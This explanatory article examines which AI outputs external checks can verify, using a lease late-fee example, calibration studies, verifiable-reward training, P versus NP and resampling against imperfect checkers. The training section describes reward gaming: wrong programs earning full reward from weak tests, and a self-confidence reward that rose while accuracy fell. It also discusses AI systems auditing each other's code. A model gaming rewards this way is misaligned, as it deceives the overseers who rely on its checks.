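# Verifiability of AI Outputs: Which Tasks Allow External Feedback to Grade the Result

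## What it means to check an AI output

The verifiability of an AI output is the degree to which something outside the model can show whether the output is right. A language model can write an essay, a medical opinion, a mathematical proof or a program. Some of these outputs can be tested, as when someone runs the program and checks whether it gives the right numbers. People rely on others without any test because the model, or the company behind it, seems reliable.

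Verifiability affects how much a user can safely do with an answer and what AI becomes good at. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls it the most predictive feature of whether AI will automate a task. In his view, trained networks automate tasks whose results can be verified, whereas hand-written software automated tasks that people could specify.

Suppose a lease charges a late fee of five percent of the monthly rent, with a minimum of $50, on any rent "not received" by the fifth of the month. (The amounts come from a real lease, which tenants challenged in the California class action *Munguia-Brown et al v. Equity Residential et al*; the rest is invented.) The landlord asks a model to write a program that takes the rent and the payment date and returns the fee. The lease does not define "received", so the landlord also asks for an opinion on whether the clause permits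 a fee when a tenant pushed a money order through the office mail slot late on the evening of the fifth, after the staff had gone home.

Both answers come from the same model and may sound equally sure. The landlord can test the program by running it, but has no comparable test for the opinion. If the rent is $2,400 and is paid late, the program should return a fee of $120. If the rent is $800, it should return $50, because five percent of $800 is only $40 and the minimum applies.

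### The terms, on this example

Running the program on cases like these is a *check*, meaning any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Research papers often call such a procedure a verifier. The result is *external feedback*, a signal about an output's quality that doesn't come from the model that produced the output or rely on that model's claims about it.

The last part of that definition is easy to overlook. Suppose the landlord also asks the model to write the test cases, including the expected fees. If the model misread the $50 minimum as a maximum, the program and the expected fees contain the same mistake, and every test may pass because the run only compares the model's program with the model's own expected fees. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research on language models that write or perform software tests, notes that two tests can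 look identical even though one is based on a written requirement and the other only on what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking, for any check, what one would cite to defend its verdict.

The landlord would point to the lease, whose fee clause is the *specification*, the statement of what a correct output must satisfy. The *ground truth* is the fact that the check is meant to establish, here the fee that each tenant really owes. The two can differ, even in mathematics, though treating them as the same is often harmless. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model on open problems and checked its results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Two of the solutions were correct for the problems as the study had worded them but made no progress on the problems their proposers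 meant. In one of them, the wording allowed a quantity to equal zero, and in that case the equation imposed no real condition.

Software that applies legal rules is harder to test, because somebody has to interpret the rule before there are any known answers to test against. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes this problem in tax software, where working out the correct result for a test case often means reading the statute. The landlord's program has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nobody disputes the fee on $2,400 paid three weeks late, but if the test case is a money order left in the mail slot on the fifth, whoever writes down the expected fee has to decide the disputed question first. The program can therefore be checked on ordinary cases, but on contested ones it is just as uncertain as the opinion.

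A check can make two kinds of error. In a *false acceptance*, it passes a wrong output. Suppose every rent in the landlord's test cases is above $1,000. Five percent of such a rent always exceeds the $50 minimum, so a program that omits the minimum will pass every test and then bill the $800 tenant $40 instead of $50. In a *false rejection*, the check fails a correct output. This happens if the program correctly returns "120" but the answer key holds "$120.00" and the check compares the two as strings of characters. How strongly a pass indicates a correct output depends on how often each error happens.

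In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the landlord's on American tax forms. Models translated the forms and their instructions into programs, which the researchers scored on accountant-prepared returns the models had never seen. Written in a single pass, Claude Fable 5.1's program got 55 percent of the returns right and GPT-6's got 95 percent. When the models could run their programs, see the results and revise, those figures rose to 92.5 and 100 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model, the weakest in the comparison, scored zero either way. Han and colleagues acknowledge that matching a finite set of worked examples, even perfectly, does not establish that a program would be right for every possible taxpayer.

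### Why confidence and explanations do not count

The landlord might ask the model for its confidence in its reading of "received". If it outputs "95 percent", that number comes from the same model as the reading, so it isn't an independent check.

A model's stated confidence can be badly off. Khaitan and colleagues had their model pick problems it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving, and state its chance on each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the stated chance averaged 61.7 percent, but the model solved only nine (10.3 percent). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98 percent confidence in the large group of answers where its confidence was highest, but only about 82 percent of them were right.

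A model's stated confidence can still be useful. Khaitan and colleagues' model gave itself at least a 75 percent chance on 17 problems and solved four of them. It solved five of the other 70, so its estimates were a decent guide to where to look first. Some models' estimates are much more accurate than this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the gap between stated probability and outcome. The two best models matched a human tester. Five did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time.

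Each of these studies measured calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence with an answer key or a proof checker. Only by using external feedback like this can anyone establish whether a model's "95 percent" answers are right 95 percent of the time, and the landlord has none for disputed lease clauses. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the landlord couldn't tell from its confidence figures which 5 percent of those answers were wrong.

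Explanations mislead more easily, because a good one seems to let readers check the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on people who knew some science but could not easily solve the problems they were given, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the AI answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 57.3 percent of the answers correct, and people who also saw an argument for it judged 66 percent correct. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer also judged 57.3 percent correct, but only 40.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 47.3 percent for people who saw the answer alone.

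These differences are modest, and each group had 25 people. The study also claims that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That looks too strong, because people who read the model's raw reasoning judged correctly just as often (60.4 percent in both groups). Whatever the size of the effect, there is still reason to distrust explanations. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), a critique of using language models to interpret legal texts, notes that "sounding correct is not necessarily the same as being correct." For example, the model could write the landlord a fluent argument that the mail slot counts as receipt, then write the other side an equally fluent argument that it doesn't.

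An explanation can lead to external feedback. If the model cites another paragraph of the lease that treats the mail slot as part of the office, the landlord can check whether that paragraph exists, and the feedback then comes from the lease rather than the explanation.

Asking the model to review its answer has the same limitation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of its day failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside help. That finding deserves little weight now, since a newer model may well catch its own mistake on a second pass. But the landlord has only the second answer and can't tell whether the model did.

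### How a check becomes a training signal

Developers also use checks to train models, through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which Karpathy called the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). *ReSyn* (2026) describes the procedure. Each question comes with an automatic check, and the model writes several attempts at an answer. The check gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. If the model wrote eight versions of the late-fee program and three passed the tests, training would shift it toward writing programs like those three. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but the model learns only what passes the tests, not what the landlord intended. If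 the tests don't catch a missing $50 minimum, a version without it earns the same 1 as a correct one.

Because outside answers are hard to obtain, researchers have tried using the model's own confidence instead. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model whenever its answer to a mathematics problem agreed with the majority of its own attempts. At first this worked about as well as training on the real answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and better settings only delayed the decline. When they trained the model on single problems using another measure of its confidence, 22 out of 25 runs only made it more confident in its initial answer. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) saw similar instability when they rewarded models for answers to which the original model already assigned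 high probability, and steady gains when they rewarded correct answers. All of these were small models doing mathematics, and He and colleagues did find the method useful on small sets of problems, so it would be rash to generalize to the largest systems. But it is hard to see how a model that is confidently wrong about "received" could learn better from a reward for confidence.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

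Mittal and colleagues give the usual definition, in which a task is verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth to measure correctness against, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. The money order fits neither category well. Whether a tenant owes a fee is hardly subjective, but nobody has a definitive answer to check against. The example is hard to classify because "can this be checked?" combines three questions.

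One question is whether a task has a right answer at all. The fee on $800 of rent clearly has one, but the best wording of a friendly reminder to tenants may just depend on whom you ask. For software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that every system has a single correct behavior, because different engineers or users may expect different results. Lawyers could argue about whether the clause has a right reading before a court rules or whether the ruling creates it.

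Another question is whether anyone can find out the answer. ConfidenceBench asks for facts such as the color of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026. Its creator confirmed the right answer, but a model without access to that corner or a record of it can only guess. In other cases, nobody can check. If a tenant swears that the money order went through the slot on the fifth, the landlord swears it was the sixth, and there was no camera, one of them is mistaken, but it may be impossible to establish which.

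The last is whether someone can find out easily enough, and soon enough, to act on the answer. The program takes seconds to test, but the fight over the real late fee lasted 11 years, according to the headline of the Daily Journal's *Tenants win $43 million against Equity Residential*. The tenants objected to the fee itself, which they said broke California's rules on damages fixed in advance by contract. They won, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Injunctive Relief, Final Damages Amount, and Entry of Judgment*, the judge confirmed that the provision was "null and void". That answer came too late to help a tenant decide whether to pay the fee that month. In the meantime, a program could have computed the fee exactly as the lease described, passed every test against the lease, and billed tenants for money they did not owe.

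### Two ways to use an output

*Instrumental use* means relying on an output for an effect that shows whether the output worked. The landlord uses the program this way when running it, comparing its fees with ones worked out by hand, and discarding it if they differ.

*Authoritative use* means treating an output as settling a question because of its source. The landlord does this when charging the tenant because the model's answer was that the clause allows it.

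Whether a model is treated as an authority depends on what people do with its output, and one person may trust the same output that another checks. A landlord who sends out the program's bills without checking any of the totals treats the program as an authority. A lawyer could instead treat the opinion as a list of arguments to look up, and discard the ones that fail. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) warns against taking language models as authorities on the ordinary meaning of legal texts. That concern applies to the landlord's use but not to the lawyer's.

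## What makes a task checkable

The landlord can test a late-fee program in seconds, while tenants needed 11 years in court to find out whether the real fee was lawful. Two AI researchers have tried to define what makes a task checkable, mainly to predict which tasks developers can train AI to do.

In July 2025 Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, listed five properties:

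- Objective truth: "everyone agrees what good solutions are."
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

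In November 2025, Karpathy gave three conditions for the environment a model practices in. It has to be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt).

Objective truth is the only condition that concerns whether a right answer exists, and even that condition is about agreement. The date of the money order would fail it because the date is disputed, even though the question has a right answer. None of the conditions in Karpathy's list requires a right answer. His examples of verifiable tasks include the "amount of time spent watching videos", which a counter can measure exactly even though there is no correct number of hours.

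Low noise and rewardability concern whether a usable check exists, while speed, scale and efficiency concern the time and resources needed to run it. A continuous reward makes each check more informative. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack one, though developers can average many pass-or-fail results instead. Resettability depends more on the task than on the check. The landlord can rerun the program repeatedly, but can't take back a bill that has already made a tenant move out.

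Neither list separates delay from effort. Wei's example of a hard-to-verify task is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. More computers or staff would reduce the effort of testing it but not the delay. A task may also be hard to check because the answer depends on facts that neither the model nor the checker has.

Six tasks score roughly as follows:

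| | Sudoku | Late-fee program, undisputed cases | Forecast of whether a tenant pays on time next month | Bison-and-broccoli diet | Opinion on "received" | Wording of a friendly reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Fast to verify | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the wait | No | No | No |
| Scalable to verify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
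| Low noise | Yes | If the tests cover the $50 minimum | Only over many forecasts | No | No | No |
| Continuous reward | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | On past records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | On past records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only by proxy |
| Delay | None | None | A month | Years | Often years | Days |
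| Hidden information | None | None | The tenant's finances | The eater's health | How a court would rule | The tenants' tastes |

Some of these scores are arguable, but they show that tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. A model can write a thousand legal opinions in an afternoon, but there is no test to separate the good ones from the bad. The diet's effects on health are a matter of fact, but each attempt takes years. A developer can sometimes avoid the delay, for example by testing payment forecasts on last year's records, as long as the model hasn't seen them.

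### Hard to find, easy to confirm

A task has *verification asymmetry* when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku may take an hour of trying digits and backing out of dead ends. You check the result by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are still in place. These checks take the same time however hard the puzzle was to solve.

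Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

People can also make a task easier to check than to solve by doing some of the work in advance. Anyone with the answer key to a competition problem can check a proposed answer at a glance. Someone has to solve the problem first to write the key, so this works for exams and training but not for questions that nobody has answered.

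Some unanswered questions have answers that are easy to check even without an answer key. One concerned the elliptic curves in a US standard for digital signatures, which help secure much of the web. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the curves in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that each came with a seed, a random-looking string of bytes that is scrambled, or hashed, to set one of the curve's coefficients. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it of choosing them to produce curves it could break. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording.

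In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude the question without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes, Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock.

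Confirming this doesn't require trusting Claude or Anthropic. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to test it. If drand48 is started with the number 871696354, which stands for 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and its output is split into 20-byte blocks, the 1,842nd block is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

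Coincidence can't explain the match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and every published seed on Valsorda's list turns up within about 7,000 blocks (2¹³) of its starting time. That gives around 2³⁹ candidates, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte strings. A search of that size is small by modern standards, but people hadn't thought to try the clock because they were looking for a sentence.

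Despite the match, Valsorda found no good explanation for why the recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Knowing where the seeds came from also doesn't prove that the curves are safe, so Valsorda makes a further argument. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates from each, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about 2³⁰ options. The technique that cryptographers had worried about used 70 bits. This rules out the technique, but a reader has to follow the reasoning, which is harder than running a program and comparing two strings.

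### What P and NP add

Computer science has a precise version of this asymmetry. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a sudoku of any size has a solution, the filled-in grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check.

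The theory of P and NP is too narrow to be a general law about work. It describes how effort grows as problems get larger, so strictly it doesn't apply to a single 9-by-9 grid. A short proof of "yes" also doesn't guarantee a short proof of "no". One filled grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but showing that a puzzle has none may take far more work. The theory also starts from an exact question, so somebody must already have decided what counts as a solution, and the landlord and the tenant can't agree on that.

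Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, deals with that earlier step by asking how far the prompt determines the answer. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The "reliability ceiling" is the fraction removed:

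R = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed this ceiling, because a model can't extract information that isn't in its input. The shortfall, 1 − R, has two parts. The resolvable gap comes from missing information that somebody could supply, such as the time the money order arrived. The subjective gap comes from things with no fixed value, such as which reminder sounds friendliest.

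A task is "fully verifiable" if both gaps are zero, as in arithmetic or code with a complete specification. It is "ideally verifiable" if only the resolvable gap remains. Majumdar puts factual questions and medical diagnosis in this category. Any subjective gap makes a task "unverifiable", as with creative writing.

The term "verifiable" is misleading because the taxonomy ignores how hard an answer is to check. Whether a computer program eventually halts depends only on the program and its input, so the question counts as fully verifiable. Yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer it for every program. The middle category also seems to overstate what can be checked. If there was no camera over the mail slot, nobody can now supply the time the money order arrived, even though someone could have recorded it then.

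### Is checking easier in general?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the halting problem to argue that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints the number 5 and stops, but there is no general method for checking whether any given program will halt.

Critics reply that a checker can reject outputs that are hard to verify. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't make sense of, you can ask for a simpler one. Likewise, if you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, checking it would take precise instruments and perhaps a definition of "tall", so you can ask for a twelve-inch pile instead.

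Another reply concerns the meaning of "verify". In NP, the checker gets a certificate along with the answer, whereas Wentworth's checker gets only the program. If the program must come with a formal proof that it halts, the proof can be checked mechanically. For yes-or-no questions, checking is in one sense never harder than solving, because anyone with an algorithm for answering the question can run it and compare the result with the claimed answer. On this view, the halting example compares writing one program of your own choosing with the different task of judging every program that anyone could write.

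The defense of the example is that a checker often does have to judge whatever it is given, particularly if an adversary is looking for inputs that fool it. An attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere in a large program, so a defender has to search all of it. Optimists answer that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so one AI system could search another's code and people would only have to confirm its findings. This helps a good deal, but fixing every reported flaw doesn't establish that none are left. And if there were flaws that people couldn't recognize even after a warning, people would mostly miss them, so it isn't very reassuring that few such flaws are known.

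How easily a result can be checked depends on the request. A landlord can easily confirm that a late-fee program charges $50 on a rent of $800. Confirming that it never overcharges anyone is harder, because that covers every possible rent and date. Rejecting any program that is unclear works well for late fees, because a clear late-fee program is easy to write. It works less well for tasks whose best answers are hard to follow, because the checker will reject many correct ones. Everyday experience also makes checking look easier than it is, because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can judge.

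### Which answers models can check

How much easier checking is than solving in practice depends on the task and on who does the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured this for language models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks with known answers. The models first solved the problems. Then, without seeing the answer key, they judged whether their own solutions and those of other models were correct.

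The study's main measure is verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100, and the checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 72 accepted answers, 75 percent are right, a gain of 15 percentage points over the model's original 60 percent. That is roughly the improvement you could hope for by having the model try again until the checker accepts an answer. The checker's accuracy can be a poor guide to this improvement. If a model is already right 95 percent of the time, a checker that accepts everything is 95 percent accurate but adds nothing. Lu and colleagues tested the gain measure on 144 pairs of solver and checker, and it predicted the real improvement better when solvers had ten attempts than when they had three.

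Checking helped most on sudoku, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) and two sets of school mathematics problems. It helped less on commonsense questions, tests of scientific and social-science knowledge, and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues argue convincingly that it helped less on the knowledge questions because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. For example, a model that doesn't know which year a treaty was signed will struggle to spot a wrong year.

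They also write that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product, which isn't quite right. Freivalds' algorithm checks one by multiplying the matrices by a random vector, which takes much less work than multiplying them by each other. Repeating the test makes a wrong verdict as unlikely as you like. So the low score may have more to do with how the models checked than with the task.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. This may be why Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained so little from a separate round of self-checking.

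These results cover what fairly small models from 2024 and 2025 could judge by reasoning in text. Other methods can check some tasks more reliably. For example, a few lines of code can check a sudoku without error. Still, the results suggest that using a second model to check answers is a weaker safeguard for factual questions than for mathematics.

### Has AI solved the checkable tasks?

Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls "verifier's law". He predicted that any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years".

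FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, is a good test because AI performed so poorly on it when Wei was writing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote its 50 original problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. Grading is still quick. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

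When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI writer henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3 percent for the leading model and zero for most others. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0 percent and Claude Fable 5 90.2 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

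Some of the rise comes from repairs to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one problem from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. These repairs can't explain most of the improvement, because the leading model at launch would have scored below 50 percent even with credit for all 19 of those problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own models' scores call for some caution. That doesn't account for Claude's score of 90.2 percent, since Claude is a competitor's model.

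FrontierMath grades answers against known solutions, so it includes only problems that someone has already solved. A harder test uses open problems whose solutions would be just as easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the result. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the four other systems solved none.

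Other efforts have also left most of their problems unsolved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Some of the successes have been major. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

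Wei's prediction is doing very well so far, and the "next few years" have hardly begun. The law behind it is less convincing. The Riemann hypothesis and the 66 Erdős problems that Astra failed to solve are about equally checkable once someone has a formal proof, so checkability can't explain why the first was solved and the others weren't. The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable problems. If a problem is still open in ten years, a defender of the law can always suggest that it has no solution.

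### Progress where checking is hard

Equally fast AI progress on tasks that are hard to check would be stronger evidence against the law. Research proofs written in ordinary prose are a partial example. First Proof (2026) had five AI systems attempt ten research problems in October and brought 30 experts together for two days to grade the results. This grading was neither fast nor scalable in Wei's sense, yet the best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of the ten problems right, two more than in the previous round. The most likely explanation is that skills learned on checkable mathematics carried over. Karpathy allows for this but describes it as crossing one's fingers and hoping that a network generalizes.

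The same proofs were worse in ways that are harder to score. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the reviewers judged its citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. These results fit the law, although First Proof also found that the leading models cited the literature much better than before.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) is weaker counterevidence than it first appears. The researchers improved small models' answers to difficult clinical questions by up to 26.5 percent, and their choice among engineering designs by 20 percent, with no exact check to pick out the good outputs. But the clinical method relied on outside guidance, because it steered the model with experts' grading criteria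 while it was writing. For the designs, the researchers generated many candidates and kept the one where the model was least uncertain toward the end of its output. That method needed no outside check, but the task was still checkable because the researchers could score the designs by comparing their shapes with known correct ones.

Part of the apparent lag on hard-to-check tasks may also come from measurement. Majumdar compared the best scores on published benchmarks. On those where the leading models had similar scores, the top scores were nearly perfect in mathematics but mostly well below the maximum in writing. He interprets this as a sign that writing depends on subjective context that no model can have. But disagreement among graders could also keep the top scores low, even as the writing improved.

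## How much a passed check proves

The chance that a passing answer is right depends on both the accuracy of the check and how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is rarely right, an answer that passes may be much less than 95 percent likely to be right.

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are right, a the chance that a right output passes, and b the chance that a wrong output passes. So b is the rate of false acceptances, and 1 − a is the rate of false rejections. Right outputs that pass make up pa of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − p)b. Dividing the right outputs that pass by everything that passes gives the probability that an accepted output is correct:

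P(right, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model writes 1,000 programs and 300 are right (p = 0.3), a check that passes 95 percent of right programs (a = 0.95) and 5 percent of wrong ones (b = 0.05) will accept 285 of the right programs and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. About 89 percent of the accepted programs are then right. If only 20 of the 1,000 are right (p = 0.02), the same check accepts 19 of those and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 28 percent of the accepted programs are right.

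Success rates this low are common on the hardest problems. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the open Erdős problems was about 3 percent. If a check with these error rates had graded attempts like those, nearly two-thirds of the accepted solutions would have been wrong.

When p is low, false acceptances matter far more than false rejections. At p = 0.02, eliminating false rejections would raise the 28 percent only to 29 percent, while halving b would raise it to 44 percent. If b is zero, a pass proves the answer is right, however rarely the model produces right answers.

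Real checks vary a lot in this respect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect checks, reports error rates for two checks on the same set of mathematics problems. A program that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. With that judge and p = 0.3, an accepted answer is about 52 percent likely to be right.

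The value of b depends on which mistakes the model tends to make, as well as on the check. The landlord's tests on rents above $1,000 catch many mistakes but never a missing $50 minimum. So b is close to 1 for a model whose usual mistake is to forget the minimum, and close to 0 for one that always includes the minimum but sometimes gets the percentage wrong.

### Trying again until something passes

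When answers take little compute to generate, a model can keep trying until one passes the check. This works very well if the check is perfect, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will solve it eventually. But an imperfect check will eventually accept an answer to every problem, including those where most passing answers are wrong.

Suppose there are 4,000 problems. The model is right 50 percent of the time on half of them and 1 percent of the time on the other half. The check never rejects a right answer (a = 1) and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones (b = 0.05).

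| | Accepted answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, one try each | 1,050 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Hard problems, one try each | 119 | 20 | 17% |
| All problems, one try each | 1,169 | 1,020 | 87% |
| Easy problems, unlimited tries | 2,000 | 1,905 | 95% |
| Hard problems, unlimited tries | 2,000 | 336 | 17% |
| All problems, unlimited tries | 4,000 | 2,241 | 56% |

Retrying raises the share of accepted answers that come from hard problems, from about a tenth after one try to half with unlimited tries. Within the easy problems and within the hard ones, the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same, because each try is a fresh draw with the same odds.

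Retrying more than doubles the number of right answers, but it also raises the number of wrong answers from 149 to 1,759. It can still be worthwhile if wrong answers do little harm. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example is to give up on a problem after four tries, or after two if a wrong answer does four times as much harm.

This result comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had language models write hundreds of programs for each task in a coding benchmark, accepted those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and used a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Most tasks were either easy or hard, and accepted programs were wrong more often as the number of tries rose. When the harm from a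 wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was set high enough, it was best not to try at all. False acceptances rose much more slowly for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find an intuitive reason for this.

They also found that some weaker models could never match GPT-4o by retrying, because GPT-4o's first attempts were right more often than the weaker models' accepted programs. They speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks. That may be true, but the formula gives the same pattern without that assumption, since a weaker model has a lower p. The models in the study are now old, but the arithmetic also applies to new ones.

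Later work covers checks that give a score instead of a verdict, so that the user has to choose a pass mark. A stricter mark lowers b, but it usually lowers a as well and requires more tries. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that as the mark gets ever stricter, the result depends on how well the check separates right from wrong among the very highest scores. If a right answer is r times as likely as a wrong one to score that high, accuracy on the problem approaches:

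rp / (rp + 1 − p)

A check can reject obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones. As a result, two checks can improve accuracy equally over the first few tries but lead to very different accuracy after many more, which Dorner and colleagues also observed on school mathematics problems. A user who sees accuracy climb from one try to five can't assume that it will keep climbing. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis to how well the model's attempts cover the right answers.

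The result also means that verifier gain can badly overstate the benefit of retrying when some problems are much harder than others. Lu and colleagues write that accuracy converges to the check's precision with unlimited retries, which holds for a single problem or for equally hard problems. In the example above, precision measured on one try per problem is 87 percent, but accuracy falls to 56 percent with unlimited retries.

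### What a second check adds

Another way to compensate for an imperfect check is to require the answer to pass a different one too. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p. A pass multiplies those odds by a/b, which is 19 when a = 0.95 and b = 0.05.

At p = 0.02, the odds start at 1 to 49. One pass raises them to 19 to 49, which is the 28 percent from before. A pass on another check with the same error rates raises them to 361 to 49, or about 88 percent. However, only about 90 percent of right answers pass both checks.

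This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer that passes one check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the other. If both checks make exactly the same errors, the probability stays at 28 percent after the second pass. If half of the wrong answers that pass one check also pass the other, the probability rises to about 42 percent.

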